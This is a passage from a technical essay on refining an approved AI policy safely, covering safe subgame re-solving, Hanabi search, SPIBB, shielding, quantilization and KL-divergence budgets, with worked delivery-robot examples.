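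They also disprove the common belief that maxmargin is always at least as good as resolving. In Coin Toss, resolving can return *p* = 1/2, which holds the opponent to 0.25, while maxmargin always returns 5/8, which gives the opponent 0.375. Maxmargin can do worse because it maximizes the smallest margin, and the opponent may not attack where the margin is smallest.

Sometimes neither method can improve even a terrible blueprint, because neither may do worse than the blueprint against any single hidden choice. Suppose a program's blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is always to play rock. An opponent who has secretly chosen scissors always loses to it, so the opt-out payoff for scissors is −1. The program can hold scissors to −1 only by playing rock every time. Both gadget games therefore return the blueprint, and an opponent who plays paper still wins every round.

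### Learning during play

All these solvers work from tables that list every situation in the subgame, which limits them to fairly small subgames. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026), a second paper by the same three researchers, applies the idea to neural networks that continue to learn during a game. The method starts from a trained network, the blueprint, and trains it further on the subgame reached in play. A small temporary network learns when the opponent would enter the subgame and when it would opt out. Another network generates hidden states that fit what the program has observed, so the program never has to list them all.

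The safety theorem applies to this method only if training converges to an equilibrium, but in a real game the program may run out of thinking time first. The opt-out payoffs are also only a network's estimates. For the theorem to apply in later subgames, the program must also continue from the weights it reached in earlier ones, because otherwise it would be refining a different strategy from the one it has been playing.

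Another form of protection comes from the training algorithm. It charges a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference strategy, here the blueprint. Let ε be the blueprint's exploitability, η the strength of the penalty and *R* the largest payoff in the game. If the program retrains on the whole game, Kubicek and colleagues prove that:

$$\text{exploitability(new)} \le \varepsilon + R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}$$

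With *R* = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, the bound is 0.21, so a good blueprint could in principle become 21 times as exploitable. Raising η to 100 lowers the bound to 0.03 but leaves the program less room to improve. The bound can fail when the program retrains on one subgame at a time and relies on the blueprint's model of the opponent, because an error confined to a subgame can cause a larger loss in the whole game. The bound also covers strategies written in a different mathematical form from the one the networks use.

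Kubicek and colleagues tested the methods on almost untrained, half-trained and fully trained blueprints in three small games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Every method improved the weak blueprints, and the one with the opt-out improved them most. But with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the opt-out method made the program slightly more exploitable. The researchers attribute this to unfinished training and noise in the estimates. When a policy is already nearly optimal, small errors in refining it can outweigh the gain.

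In games too large for such calculations, they played refined programs against blueprints from separate training runs. Those blueprints received the same extra computing time for ordinary training. In *Battleship*, the programs that learned during play won more than 80% of games. The unsafe version often beat the one with the opt-out. The opponents weren't looking for weaknesses in the refined strategy, so a high win rate is weak evidence of how it would do against one that was.

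After each game, the program discarded what it had learned and went back to the blueprint. In early experiments without this reset, training on one subgame changed the program's play in others, because they all share the same network weights, and its overall performance fell. A strategy stored in a table can be changed in one subgame without affecting the others. Kubicek and colleagues leave open how to keep a network's improvements from one game to the next.

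## Replanning when the environment is not an adversary

Most of what a deployed agent encounters is not trying to defeat it, such as weather that closes streets, colleagues who keep agreements, and road users pursuing their own goals. A guarantee that holds against every opponent also holds in these settings, but keeping it can mean giving up much of the gain from replanning, as it did in several of the poker tests. An agent that assumes a less hostile environment can gain more, but it can also lose more if that assumption is false.

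### What a wrong assumption costs in Coin Toss

Coin Toss, the guessing game from the previous section, is small enough to show both amounts. Brown and Sandholm use it to show how badly unsafe solving, which always guesses Heads in this game, can do against a best response. But sometimes the opponent does follow its blueprint, as unsafe solving assumes.

Such an opponent plays on with three quarters of its Heads and half of its Tails, and sells the rest. If playing on earns it *h* with Heads and *t* with Tails, its average winnings per game are:

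$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac34 h\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \cdot (-0.5) + \tfrac12 t\right)$$

Against the program's blueprint, *h* is 0 and *t* is 0.5, so the opponent wins 0.0625. Against a program that always guesses Heads, *h* is −1 and *t* is 1, so the opponent loses 0.1875. The table gives results from the program's side.

| Program's strategy | Opponent keeps to its blueprint | Opponent plays a best response |
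|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | −0.0625 | −0.50 |
| Always guess Heads | +0.1875 | −0.75 |
| Change | +0.25 | −0.25 |

If the chance of facing a best-responder is *q*, the average change is 0.25(1 − *q*) − 0.25*q*, or 0.25(1 − 2*q*). Unsafe solving therefore gives an average gain if *q* is below one half.

That threshold is high because the blueprint is so poor. Suppose the program could use a safe method, which never forfeits and guesses Heads with some probability *p* of at least a quarter. It then wins 0.25*p* − 0.0625 against the predictable opponent and loses *p* − 0.25 to a best-responder. Raising *p* adds a quarter as much to its winnings against the predictable opponent as it adds to its losses against the best-responder, so *p* = 1 is worthwhile only if *q* is below one fifth. Approvers who compare a risky refinement only with the old policy will accept it too readily if a safer refinement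 was available.

The program also has to estimate *q*, which is difficult because an opponent can behave predictably until the stakes are high. A software assistant faces the same problem when its tools usually return genuine results but occasionally return text planted by an attacker. With street closures and ice, *q* is practically zero, and a stronger result is available.

### Improving a policy when the chances are fixed and known

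Whether a path freezes does not depend on the robot's plans. If closures and skids have fixed probabilities and the robot knows them, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the refined policy does at least as well on average as the approved one, from every state.

Write *V*(*s*) for the approved policy's value from state *s*. The value of taking action *a* once and returning to the approved policy afterwards is:

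$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V(s')$$

The robot may switch to action *a* whenever *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *V*(*s*). If the approved policy prescribes a single action, that action always passes the test, so the robot always has at least one permitted action.

The proof adds one changed step at a time. Let *W*<sub>n</sub>(*s*) be the value of making the new choices for *n* steps and following the approved policy after that. With no new choices, *W*<sub>0</sub> is just *V*. Now suppose that *W*<sub>n</sub> is at least *V* in every state, and let *a* be the new policy's action in *s*. Then:

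$$W_{n+1}(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, W_n(s') \;\ge\; R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V(s') = Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V(s)$$

So if *n* new steps do no harm, neither do *n* + 1. If every trip ends within *n* steps, *W*<sub>n</sub> is the new policy's value, which completes the proof. If trips have no fixed end, γ makes the steps beyond *n* count for less and less as *n* grows, so the conclusion is the same.

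The robot can therefore check each change separately. Suppose a short cut saves a minute on the way to a crossing where the approved policy waits three minutes for the signal, and a footbridge over the same road takes one minute. The robot tests the short cut assuming it will still wait at the crossing, tests the footbridge by itself, and adopts both. In the version of Coin Toss with two guessing subgames, two improvements cancelled each other out because the opponent considered both before choosing which coins to play on with. Here, conditions at the crossing don't depend on which changes the robot adopts.

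The theorem covers a single score. A short cut that saves time can also take the robot past the pond more often, and the average delivery time won't show it. Approvers can address this by also requiring that each changed action doesn't raise the chance of harm if the robot follows the approved policy afterwards. The same proof then applies to the chance of harm as well as delivery time, so no combination of changes that pass both tests can raise the risk. This requirement is stricter than the limit on total risk that a probabilistic shield enforces.

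### How much a slightly wrong model can cost

The robot never knows the probabilities exactly. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any group of next states differs from the true probability by at most ε. If the model's probability of sliding into the pond is 10% and the true probability is 30%, the error is 0.2.

Imagine a real trip and a simulated one running side by side under the same policy, with the luck arranged so that they agree as often as possible. At each step they part with probability at most ε, so over *n* steps they part with probability at most *n*ε. If no two trips can differ by more than *D* in total score, the model's estimate of any policy's value is wrong by at most *n*ε*D*. A new plan that looks at least as good as the approved one can be overestimated by that much while the approved policy is underestimated by as much again, which gives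 a standard bound:

$$V_{\text{true}}(\text{new}) \;\ge\; V_{\text{true}}(\text{approved}) - 2n\varepsilon D$$

For a trip with 20 decisions, an error of one percentage point at each, and delivery times between 10 and 40 minutes, the loss could be as much as 2 × 20 × 0.01 × 30 = 12 minutes, which is as long as the whole approved trip down Mill Street. The actual loss would usually be far smaller, because a 12-minute loss is possible only if the errors favour the new plan and count against the old one at nearly every step.

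Records of real trips reduce the bound. If the approvers have timed the approved policy, only the new plan's estimate can be wrong, and the bound falls from 12 minutes to 6. A short detour reduces it further if it rejoins a route whose remaining time is on record. With three unfamiliar decisions, the error is at most 3 × 0.01 × 30, or 0.9 minutes, so a detour that the model expects to save two minutes is a real improvement. None of this helps if the model has no state for the barrier, because ε can then be as large as 1.

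### Partners who keep to an agreement

An agent can also treat other people and programs as part of a known random environment if it knows the policy they follow. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and hints are limited. Good teams agree beforehand on conventions, which serve as the blueprint, so that a hint or a discard conveys more than its literal meaning.

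In the simplest version, one player searches and everyone else follows the blueprint. The searcher lists the hands it might hold and rules out any that would have led its partner to act differently. For each possible move, it simulates many games from the remaining hands, with everyone following the blueprint after that move. It then chooses the move with the highest average score. An unusual move may mislead the partner, but the simulations include the partner's reaction, so the search accounts for the misunderstanding.

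The other players' fixed conventions behave like the weather, so the step-by-step proof above applies. One player's search can't lower the expected score if the others really follow the blueprint, the searcher knows that blueprint exactly, and its estimates are accurate. Lerer and colleagues also allow for estimates from a limited number of simulations. With *N* simulations per move, |*A*| possible moves and a game of at most *n* turns, the loss is at most:

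$$\frac{2\,n\,D\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The guarantee is weak at practical sizes. For 40 turns, 20 moves and a range of 25 points, bringing the bound down to one point takes 1.6 billion simulations per move, while the actual search used about 150,000 in a whole game. The scores, given here for two players, are better evidence.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search together |
|---|---|---|---|
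| SmartBot, written by hand | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| A network trained by reinforcement learning | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| SAD, the best learned policy at the time | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

With SAD as the blueprint, search by one player raised the share of perfect games from 56.1% to 71.1%, and search by two players raised it to 75.5%. Search by one player also improved every blueprint tested in games with three, four and five players.

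Two players who search independently can play badly, because each wrongly assumes that the other is following the blueprint and so draws false conclusions from the other's moves. Sometimes a player ruled out every hand it could hold, and the experimenters had to add some uncertainty about the partner's strategy to make the program run. With SmartBot's conventions, the average score then fell from 22.99 to about 14. When players departed from the blueprint only for an expected gain of at least 0.2 points, the score recovered to as much as 24.18, slightly below the 24.21 that a single searcher achieved.

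To search together safely, the players must agree in advance on both the blueprint and the search procedure, including the random numbers the search uses. When one player searches, the others repeat the same calculation for every hand that player might hold to work out what each possible move would have meant. The searcher must do this too, including for hands it knows it doesn't have, because its partners can't rule them out.

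A two-player game starts with nearly 10 million possible hands. The players therefore agree on a limit and return to the blueprint when the number of possible hands exceeds it. Alternatively, they let one player search and delay the calculation until later hints have ruled out most hands. With a limit of 10,000, some player could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% for a single searcher, but this took about a thousand times as many simulations.

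Two delivery robots might have a convention that the eastbound one gives way in the school lane. If only one robot replans, the other can carry on as before, but if both replan separately, each may drive into the lane expecting the other to wait. They need either a shared procedure or a rule that only one may depart from the convention at a time.

Lerer and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume perfect knowledge of the partner for cars from one company or robots in one factory, and they leave imperfect models to future work. People don't follow a published blueprint, but a program can learn one from records of their play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a Hanabi search that starts from a policy trained to imitate human players and is penalized for moving away from it. The search predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation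 policy and scored much better when playing with copies of itself. This is promising, but scores with copies don't show how well the search would play with people.

All the searches in the 2019 experiments look only one move ahead. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) retrains the policy briefly during play, which lets one player look three moves ahead in 88 seconds per move. With the older method, joint search over two moves would have to consider about 20<sup>20</sup> combined policies. The newer method helped most in a harder variant with only two hints. In the normal game, the blueprint was already so strong that more search could improve play only a little.

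### Opponents who are partly predictable

An opponent can be predictable in some ways and still adapt in others. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, let a poker program choose how far to rely on a prediction. The program estimates the probability *p̂*(*I*) that the opponent enters the subgame with hand *I*. The margin *M*(*I*) is again the amount by which the new strategy lowers what the opponent can make with that hand. For a number α between 0 and 1, the program maximises:

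$$\alpha \sum_I \hat p(I)\, M(I) + (1-\alpha) \min_I M(I)$$

At α = 0 this is maxmargin, which protects the weakest point regardless of which hands are likely. At α = 1 the program uses only its estimate of which hands are likely. In Coin Toss, with an estimated 60% chance of Heads, it guesses Heads five eighths of the time until α reaches 5/6, and above that it always guesses Heads. This change doubles its winnings against an opponent who keeps to the blueprint, from about 0.09 to 0.19 per game, but also doubles what a best-responder can win, from 0.375 to 0.75. In a game this small, raising α changes the strategy abruptly rather than gradually, and Liu and colleagues report that even in larger games α needs tuning for each purpose.

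They also bound the risk. Let Δ be the largest error in the blueprint's estimates of the opponent's values, and let τ be the largest relative difference between the estimated entry probabilities and those of an equilibrium opponent. As long as the denominator is positive:

$$\text{exploitability(new)} \le \text{exploitability(best)} + \frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\tau+1)\alpha}$$

Here "best" means the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. At α = 0 the extra term is 2Δ, as for maxmargin. If τ is 0.5, the term doubles at α = 0.25, and there is no bound at α = 0.5. Since τ compares the estimate with equilibrium play, it can be large even when the estimate is perfectly accurate. The guarantee is weakest against opponents who make the largest mistakes, who are also the most worth exploiting.

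The method predicts only which hands the opponent holds on entering the subgame, and assumes the opponent plays as well as possible from then on. A variant that also relies on a predicted strategy for the rest of the subgame did far worse in an experiment where the prediction was slightly wrong. The figures for exploitability and for winnings against the actual opponent are on the paper's own scales.

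| Reliance on the prediction | Exploitability, entry only | Exploitability, whole strategy | Winnings, entry only | Winnings, whole strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.43 | 29.43 | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| 0.3 | 28.06 | 34.75 | 6.21 | 1.63 |
| 0.7 | 41.95 | 134.37 | 6.00 | −27.22 |
| 1.0 | 55.10 | 981.47 | 3.30 | −88.94 |

Moderate reliance on the entry probabilities improved both measures. Full reliance won less than no reliance, even against the opponent the program was trying to exploit. The opponents were equilibrium strategies with random changes and didn't adapt, so the winnings are probably what a program would win against a steady, slightly flawed player.

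Over many games, a program can also limit its risk to what the opponent has already lost through mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) adapts this older idea to a flawed blueprint. The program keeps a tally, starting at zero, that grows whenever the opponent's observed play falls short of a best response. It departs from the blueprint to exploit its model of the opponent only when the tally covers the extra loss this could cause.

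Suppose that in Coin Toss both players see the coin after each game. The blueprint loses 0.50 in the worst case and always guessing Heads loses 0.75, so the program needs 0.25 in the tally before it can try this. If the opponent plays on with Heads, it gives away 0.50. Heads comes up half the time, so this mistake adds 0.25, which is enough for one attempt. If the opponent then plays a best response, the tally returns to zero and the program goes back to the blueprint.

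This ensures that the program does no worse on average than the blueprint's own worst case. That standard is low against an opponent who isn't looking for weaknesses. The Coin Toss blueprint loses only 0.0625 per game to the predictable opponent, so a program could do considerably worse while still meeting a guarantee to lose no more than 0.50. Approvers who expect mostly harmless opponents should compare the refinement with what the blueprint would have earned against them.

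### Parties who respond without being enemies

Many parties respond to an agent's policy because they have their own interests. For example, a café owner might let a robot delivering medicine cut through her yard because it crosses slowly. A planner that assumes the gate will stay open will find that crossing at full speed saves a minute. Once the robot speeds up, the owner locks the gate, and the robot has to go around. She gains nothing from delaying the medicine, and a model that treated her as an adversary would have predicted that she would lock the gate from the start.

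In game theory, this is a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower responds in whatever way is best for itself, which may help or hurt the leader. *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Ling and Brown, 2021) gives an example in which the leader earns 1.5 under its blueprint. If the leader re-solves the subgame assuming the follower will behave as before, it expects to earn 2. But the follower sees that the subgame is now worse for it and takes a different path earlier in the game, so the leader earns 0.5.

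In Ling and Brown's second example, refining one of two subgames would raise the leader's payoff from 1 to 1.5, and the follower would have no reason to object. But the follower knows that the leader would have refined the other subgame too if play had gone there. With both refined, the follower expects −1 from continuing towards them, so it chooses another action before reaching either. As in poker, the refinement has to be judged over all the places where it could occur. Ling and Brown assume that the follower knows the leader's whole program and responds to it.

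Their remedy is to limit how much the refinement may change the follower's payoffs. The refined strategy must keep the follower's payoff at or above a lower bound where the blueprint relies on the follower going, and at or below an upper bound where the blueprint relies on it staying away. A single pass through the follower's decisions computes these bounds, and the leader then optimises within them. Ling and Brown prove that this never leaves the leader worse off than its blueprint.

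Two-player poker does not need the lower bounds, because any loss to the opponent is a gain for the program. A safe poker refinement only has to stop the opponent from gaining. With the café owner, the robot also has to stop her from losing too much, so its approvers could cap its speed in the yard even though a faster crossing would break no safety rule. People do not read a robot's source code, so she might not notice the faster crossings for a few weeks. A trial of a few days would then show an improvement that disappears once she notices.

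A dispatcher who advises several parties has a similar problem. Ling and Fang (2022), in *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, consider a mediator who privately recommends actions to two players and refines the recommendations during play. They call a refinement safe if each player has either no reason to disobey or no more reason than under the blueprint. It is fully safe if the players' total payoff when both obey is also at least as high as under the blueprint. Without this payoff condition, a refinement could keep both players obedient but leave them worse off overall. Their algorithms cover only games without chance events.

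### A certificate for games with several players

Nobody has found a method of re-solving that is guaranteed in advance to be safe with three or more independent players. Li and Huang check each new strategy after computing it and before using it. They measure the best-response gap, which is the most that any single player could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. When one player changes its strategy in a subgame, this gap rises by at most the sum of four terms.

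| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Activation | What the player could have gained in the subgame against the others' blueprint strategies, which its own blueprint left uncollected |
| Solve error | The part of that gain that the new strategy still misses |
| Margin deficits | How much more each opponent could make in the subgame than the blueprint promised it, added over all opponents and weighted by how often the cards and the other players' choices lead there |
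| Structural tax | How far the change could alter the total of everyone's payoffs |

The activation term is surprising because taking a gain that the blueprint passed up can raise the gap. In one example, an opponent can end the game and take 1 from the player, or let the player choose between a draw and winning 1. Under the blueprint, the opponent continues and the player chooses the draw, so each could gain 1 by changing. If the player switches to the win, it has nothing more to gain, but the opponent now loses 1 and could instead win 1 by ending the game, so the gap rises to 2.

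The new strategy does better against the old opponent and is no more exploitable than before. The larger gap gives the opponent more reason to change its behaviour, and if it does, the player won't keep its gain. For an approver, a low gap is evidence that the other parties will probably keep behaving as they did when the approver examined the policy.

The margin deficits cover all the opponents because a change in the player's action can move money between them. Suppose the new action takes 1 from the second player and gives it to the third. The second player could avoid the loss by changing its own action, so the gap rises by 1. But the most the second player can make is the same as before, so the rise can't be detected from its margin. It can be detected from the third player's margin, because that player now has more money. This can't happen with only two players, since there is no other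 opponent to receive the money.

The structural tax covers changes that destroy value, as when an action lowers another player's payoff by 1 and benefits nobody. It is zero when the payoffs always add up to the same total, as in poker without a house fee. With fees of up to 10%, it reached 8.4% of the largest payoff in one of the test games, though the totals changed far less than that. Outside card games, actions such as blocking a road can destroy a lot of value, and the bound could become too large to be useful.

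After each re-solve, the program calculates how well each opponent could do against the new strategy in the subgame and computes the bound. If the bound exceeds a tolerance, the program keeps the blueprint. Li and Huang tested this rule with a tolerance of 0.02 antes on three-player versions of two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. The figures below are for updates from the standard gadget game.

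| | Kuhn | Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that raised the gap by more than 0.02 | 29% | 2% |
| Updates the certificate accepted | 41% | 86% |
| Largest rise among accepted updates | 0.0182 | 0.0135 |

The certificate accepted no harmful update in either game, but it also rejected many harmless ones. On Kuhn, 71% of the updates were within the tolerance and the certificate accepted only 41%, a gap of 30 percentage points, compared with 12 on Leduc. With a tolerance of zero, it accepted no updates on Kuhn and 47% on Leduc. Moving only a quarter of the way from the blueprint to the new strategy cut the harmful share on Kuhn from 29% to 2% without a certificate.

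The check takes much less time than the re-solve. In six-player Kuhn poker, a typical re-solve took 170 minutes and the certificate took 27 seconds. But the tolerance applies to each update, and the bounds add up over successive updates, so ten accepted updates could raise the gap by 0.2. The proof also requires subgames that run to the end of the game, which excludes the depth-limited search that large games need. The gap accounts for only one player changing at a time, so it gives no protection against two who change together.

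### Why a harmless environment does not make search harmless

An agent can still mislead itself when nothing in the environment responds to it. Suppose the delivery robot compares 100 new routes, none of which would save any time. It estimates the saving for each from simulated trips, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard error of 1 minute. The probability that a single estimate is below 2.46 minutes is 0.99305. The probability that all of them are is:

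$$0.99305^{100} \approx 0.50$$

The best-looking route appears to save more than 2.46 minutes half the time, and about 2.5 minutes on average. Each estimate is right on average, but choosing the highest introduces an error, because the highest estimate is usually the one most inflated by luck. The average overestimate is about 1.5 minutes with 10 routes and about 3.2 minutes with 1,000.

If none of the routes is truly faster or slower than the approved one, switching loses no time. But suppose all 100 are a minute slower. The best of them still appears to save 1.5 minutes, so the robot switches and loses a minute. The policy improvement theorem doesn't prevent this, because it requires the true values of *Q*. The error term in the Hanabi theorem allows for this effect, and the proof bounds the expected value of the largest error among all the moves the searcher compares.

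The simplest remedy is to evaluate the winning route again with new simulations. The second estimate wasn't used to select the route, so on average it equals the true value, here a loss of one minute. The robot can also require a larger predicted gain before it leaves the approved route. With 100 routes that offer no real gain and a standard error of 1 minute, at least one will exceed a threshold of 3.3 minutes about 5% of the time. In Hanabi, a threshold of only 0.05 points raised the average score even when the program ran many simulations. Using four times as many simulations for every route would halve the standard error and reduce the overestimate to about 1.25 minutes.

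Running more simulations doesn't help if an error in the model makes the wrong route look better. If the park path is dry in the model but frozen in reality, every new batch of simulated trips will show the same false saving. The estimate will look increasingly precise, and the error will become apparent only when the robot drives onto the ice.

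## Limiting departures from the approved policy when data are scarce

Overestimates can mislead a planner, and they are usually largest for the options it has tried least. Approvers can reduce this danger by letting the agent depart from the approved policy, here called the baseline, only as far as the evidence supports. Researchers have set such limits by counting observations, by capping how much more likely any action may become, and by capping the agent's total distance from the baseline. All three methods assume that the baseline does something sensible in the current situation. The baseline may not do so when the agent meets an unforeseen barrier, and the agent then needs someone to ask.

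### Copying the baseline where observations are few

Suppose that on mornings when Mill Street is closed, the approved policy has the delivery robot choose its route at random, with a 60% chance of taking the lane, 30% the park and 10% the main road. After 30 closures, it has taken the lane 18 times, the park 9 times and the main road 3 times. The three trips along the main road were very fast. A planner that ignored how few trips these were would now use the main road every time, although traffic could easily have been light on those three mornings by chance.

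Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a rule usually called SPIBB. The designers choose a minimum number of observations, *N*. If the data contain fewer than *N* examples of an action in a state, the new policy copies the baseline policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least *N* examples.

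With a minimum of five observations, the main road keeps its 10% share whether its three trips went well or badly. The other 90% goes to the lane or the park, whichever has done better. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that lets the share of a rarely seen action fall but not rise. The variant has no proof of safety, yet it was safer and more successful than the original in most of their tests. However, if it cuts the main road's share to zero, a robot that is still learning gets no new data about that road. Under the strict rule, the robot takes the main road on one closed morning in ten, so it should have its five observations after about 20 more closures.

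The proof compares performance in the real environment, ρ, with performance in the model estimated from the data, ρ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\rho(\text{new}) \ge \rho(\text{baseline}) + \big[\hat\rho(\text{new}) - \hat\rho(\text{baseline})\big] - \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible total reward. The bracket is the gain the data appear to show, and the last term allows for errors in the data. The proof also requires that the baseline collected the data.

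This guarantee is vacuous with practical amounts of data. One of the test problems is a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest possible reward of 1. With *N* = 10 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 181, so the bound excludes only losses far larger than any policy could incur. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action in every state, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

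In the grid, the agent moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size and looked separately at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning, which treats the estimated model as true, improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies. This happened even with large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them. SPIBB scored at or above the baseline even in the worst 1%, falling slightly below it only when both the minimum and the dataset were very small. A method that planned for the worst model consistent with the data did worse than ordinary learning, because it learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal.

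The rule is most useful when the baseline is already good. In randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary learning improved on it safely, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was close to the best policy, only SPIBB stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. Approvers presumably accept a policy because it performs well, so they usually have a good baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer version of the rule improved both safety and average performance when *N* was 10.

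Laroche and colleagues also applied the rule to a neural network steering a simulated helicopter. The helicopter's exact state never repeats, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. Without the rule, training made the policy worse than the baseline on average. With the minimum set at eight or more, training improved both the average and the worst 10% of runs.

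### Adding a shield to the copied policy

The rule preserves the approved policy's dangerous actions as well as its safe ones. If the approved policy drives fast beside the pond on 10% of trips and the robot has done so only three times, the new policy will also do so on 10% of trips.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, May 2026) combines SPIBB with a shield computed from the same dataset. Like earlier interval-based shields, this one removes any action whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold. The method divides the baseline's probability for each forbidden action equally among the allowed ones, and SPIBB then improves on this corrected baseline. If the threshold can be met in every state, then with a chosen probability, 90% in the experiments, the true risk of every allowed action is within the threshold.

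That assurance covers one action at a time, so risk can still build up over an episode. The threshold in three of the four test problems was 20%. The performance guarantee for the new policy is also now relative to the corrected baseline rather than the one the approvers accepted.

Over 1,000 repetitions, the shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones on small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the difference usually disappeared as the data grew. The largest problem was a version of *Pac-Man* with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake full of holes, the policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

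The shielded versions had extra information in the comparison, because Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. This knowledge probably accounts for much of the advantage on small datasets. If the intervals must cover 1,000 transitions with 90% confidence, the margin of error after three observations is about 1.28, which is wider than the whole range of possible probabilities. The intervals are then almost uninformative, and the shield has to rely on the designers' knowledge of which transitions are possible.

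### Sampling from the baseline's best options

Counting works only if situations recur often enough. For a plan that the robot will carry out once, approvers can instead limit how much more likely the refinement makes any option. Jessica Taylor studied one such method, quantilization, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's options by estimated value, keeps the best ones with a combined baseline probability of *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its baseline probability.

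No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *b*(*x*) is the baseline's probability for option *x* and *c*(*x*) is its cost, which can't be negative, then:

$$\sum_x \text{new}(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{b(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\times \text{expected cost under the baseline}$$

Suppose the robot's baseline could produce a million route plans with equal probability, and one of them crosses the building site and is certain to hurt someone. If that plan has the highest estimated value, perhaps because the planner's model leaves out cranes, a planner that always takes the highest-valued plan will choose it. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer picks at random among the 10,000 highest-valued plans, so the chance of harm rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. It can't rise by more than this factor of 100, even if the estimates favour exactly the wrong plans. The designers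 don't need to know what the harm is, as long as it is rare enough under the baseline.

The drawback is that this limit also applies to rare good plans. If the baseline would find an excellent route once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would choose it only once in 10,000. If the baseline always does the same thing, the quantilizer does too, because it has no alternatives to choose from.

The random choice must also cover the whole plan. If the robot quantilizes three decisions separately, each with *q* = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become 100 × 100 × 100 times as likely, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into a certainty. The bound also assumes that the harm from each action stays the same when the policy changes. A thief who notices that the robot now favours a few routes can make those routes more harmful.

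### Budgets for divergence

Developers of language models more often limit the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *x* is everything the agent does in an episode:

$$D(\text{new}\,\|\,b) = \sum_x \text{new}(x)\,\ln\frac{\text{new}(x)}{b(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action the baseline never takes. For a whole episode, it equals the expected sum of the divergences at the individual steps.

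The way to make an event certain with the least divergence from the baseline is to act as the baseline does in the episodes where the event happens. If the event has baseline probability *p*, each of those episodes becomes 1/*p* times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/*p*). For a one-in-a-million event, this is 13.8 nats, or about 0.014 nats per step over an episode of 1,000 steps. An average limit of 0.014 nats per step would therefore allow a policy that makes the event certain, even though the limit looks very tight.

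A strict cap of 0.014 nats on every step would not help much. If the baseline takes some harmful action with probability one in a million at each step, the agent can raise that to about 0.2% and stay within the cap. The chance that it takes the action at least once in 1,000 steps is then about 88%.

A quantilizer restricts rare events much more tightly than a limit on average divergence of the same size. With *q* = 0.01, its divergence from the approved policy can reach ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, but it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000. An agent limited only to 4.6 nats of divergence can raise that probability to about 38%, because the limit applies to the average change across options rather than the change to each one.

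Many systems penalize divergence from the approved policy instead of setting a fixed budget for it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is then the approved one with each option's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 1 per nat and the approved policy gives an option a probability of one in a million. If that option scores 10 points more than every other option, its probability rises to about 2%. If it scores 20 points more, its probability rises to 99.8%, so one badly overestimated reward can outweigh the penalty.

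Divergence budgets protect far better against random errors than against optimisation. Noise that slightly changes the robot's choices at each of 1,000 steps will seldom cause one particular disaster. A planner, however, searches for the change that raises its score most and can use the entire budget on it, so if the score is wrong there, the plan will be wrong too. Most safe policies are probably within a modest divergence of a harmful one, since the two need to differ in only one rare situation.

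Developers can start with a small budget and raise it in stages, checking the agent's behaviour each time. This should catch harms that grow gradually. It is less reliable for rare harms, because even a budget of one nat allows an event's probability to rise from one in a million to about 9.5%, and the situation in which the event happens may not come up during the checks.

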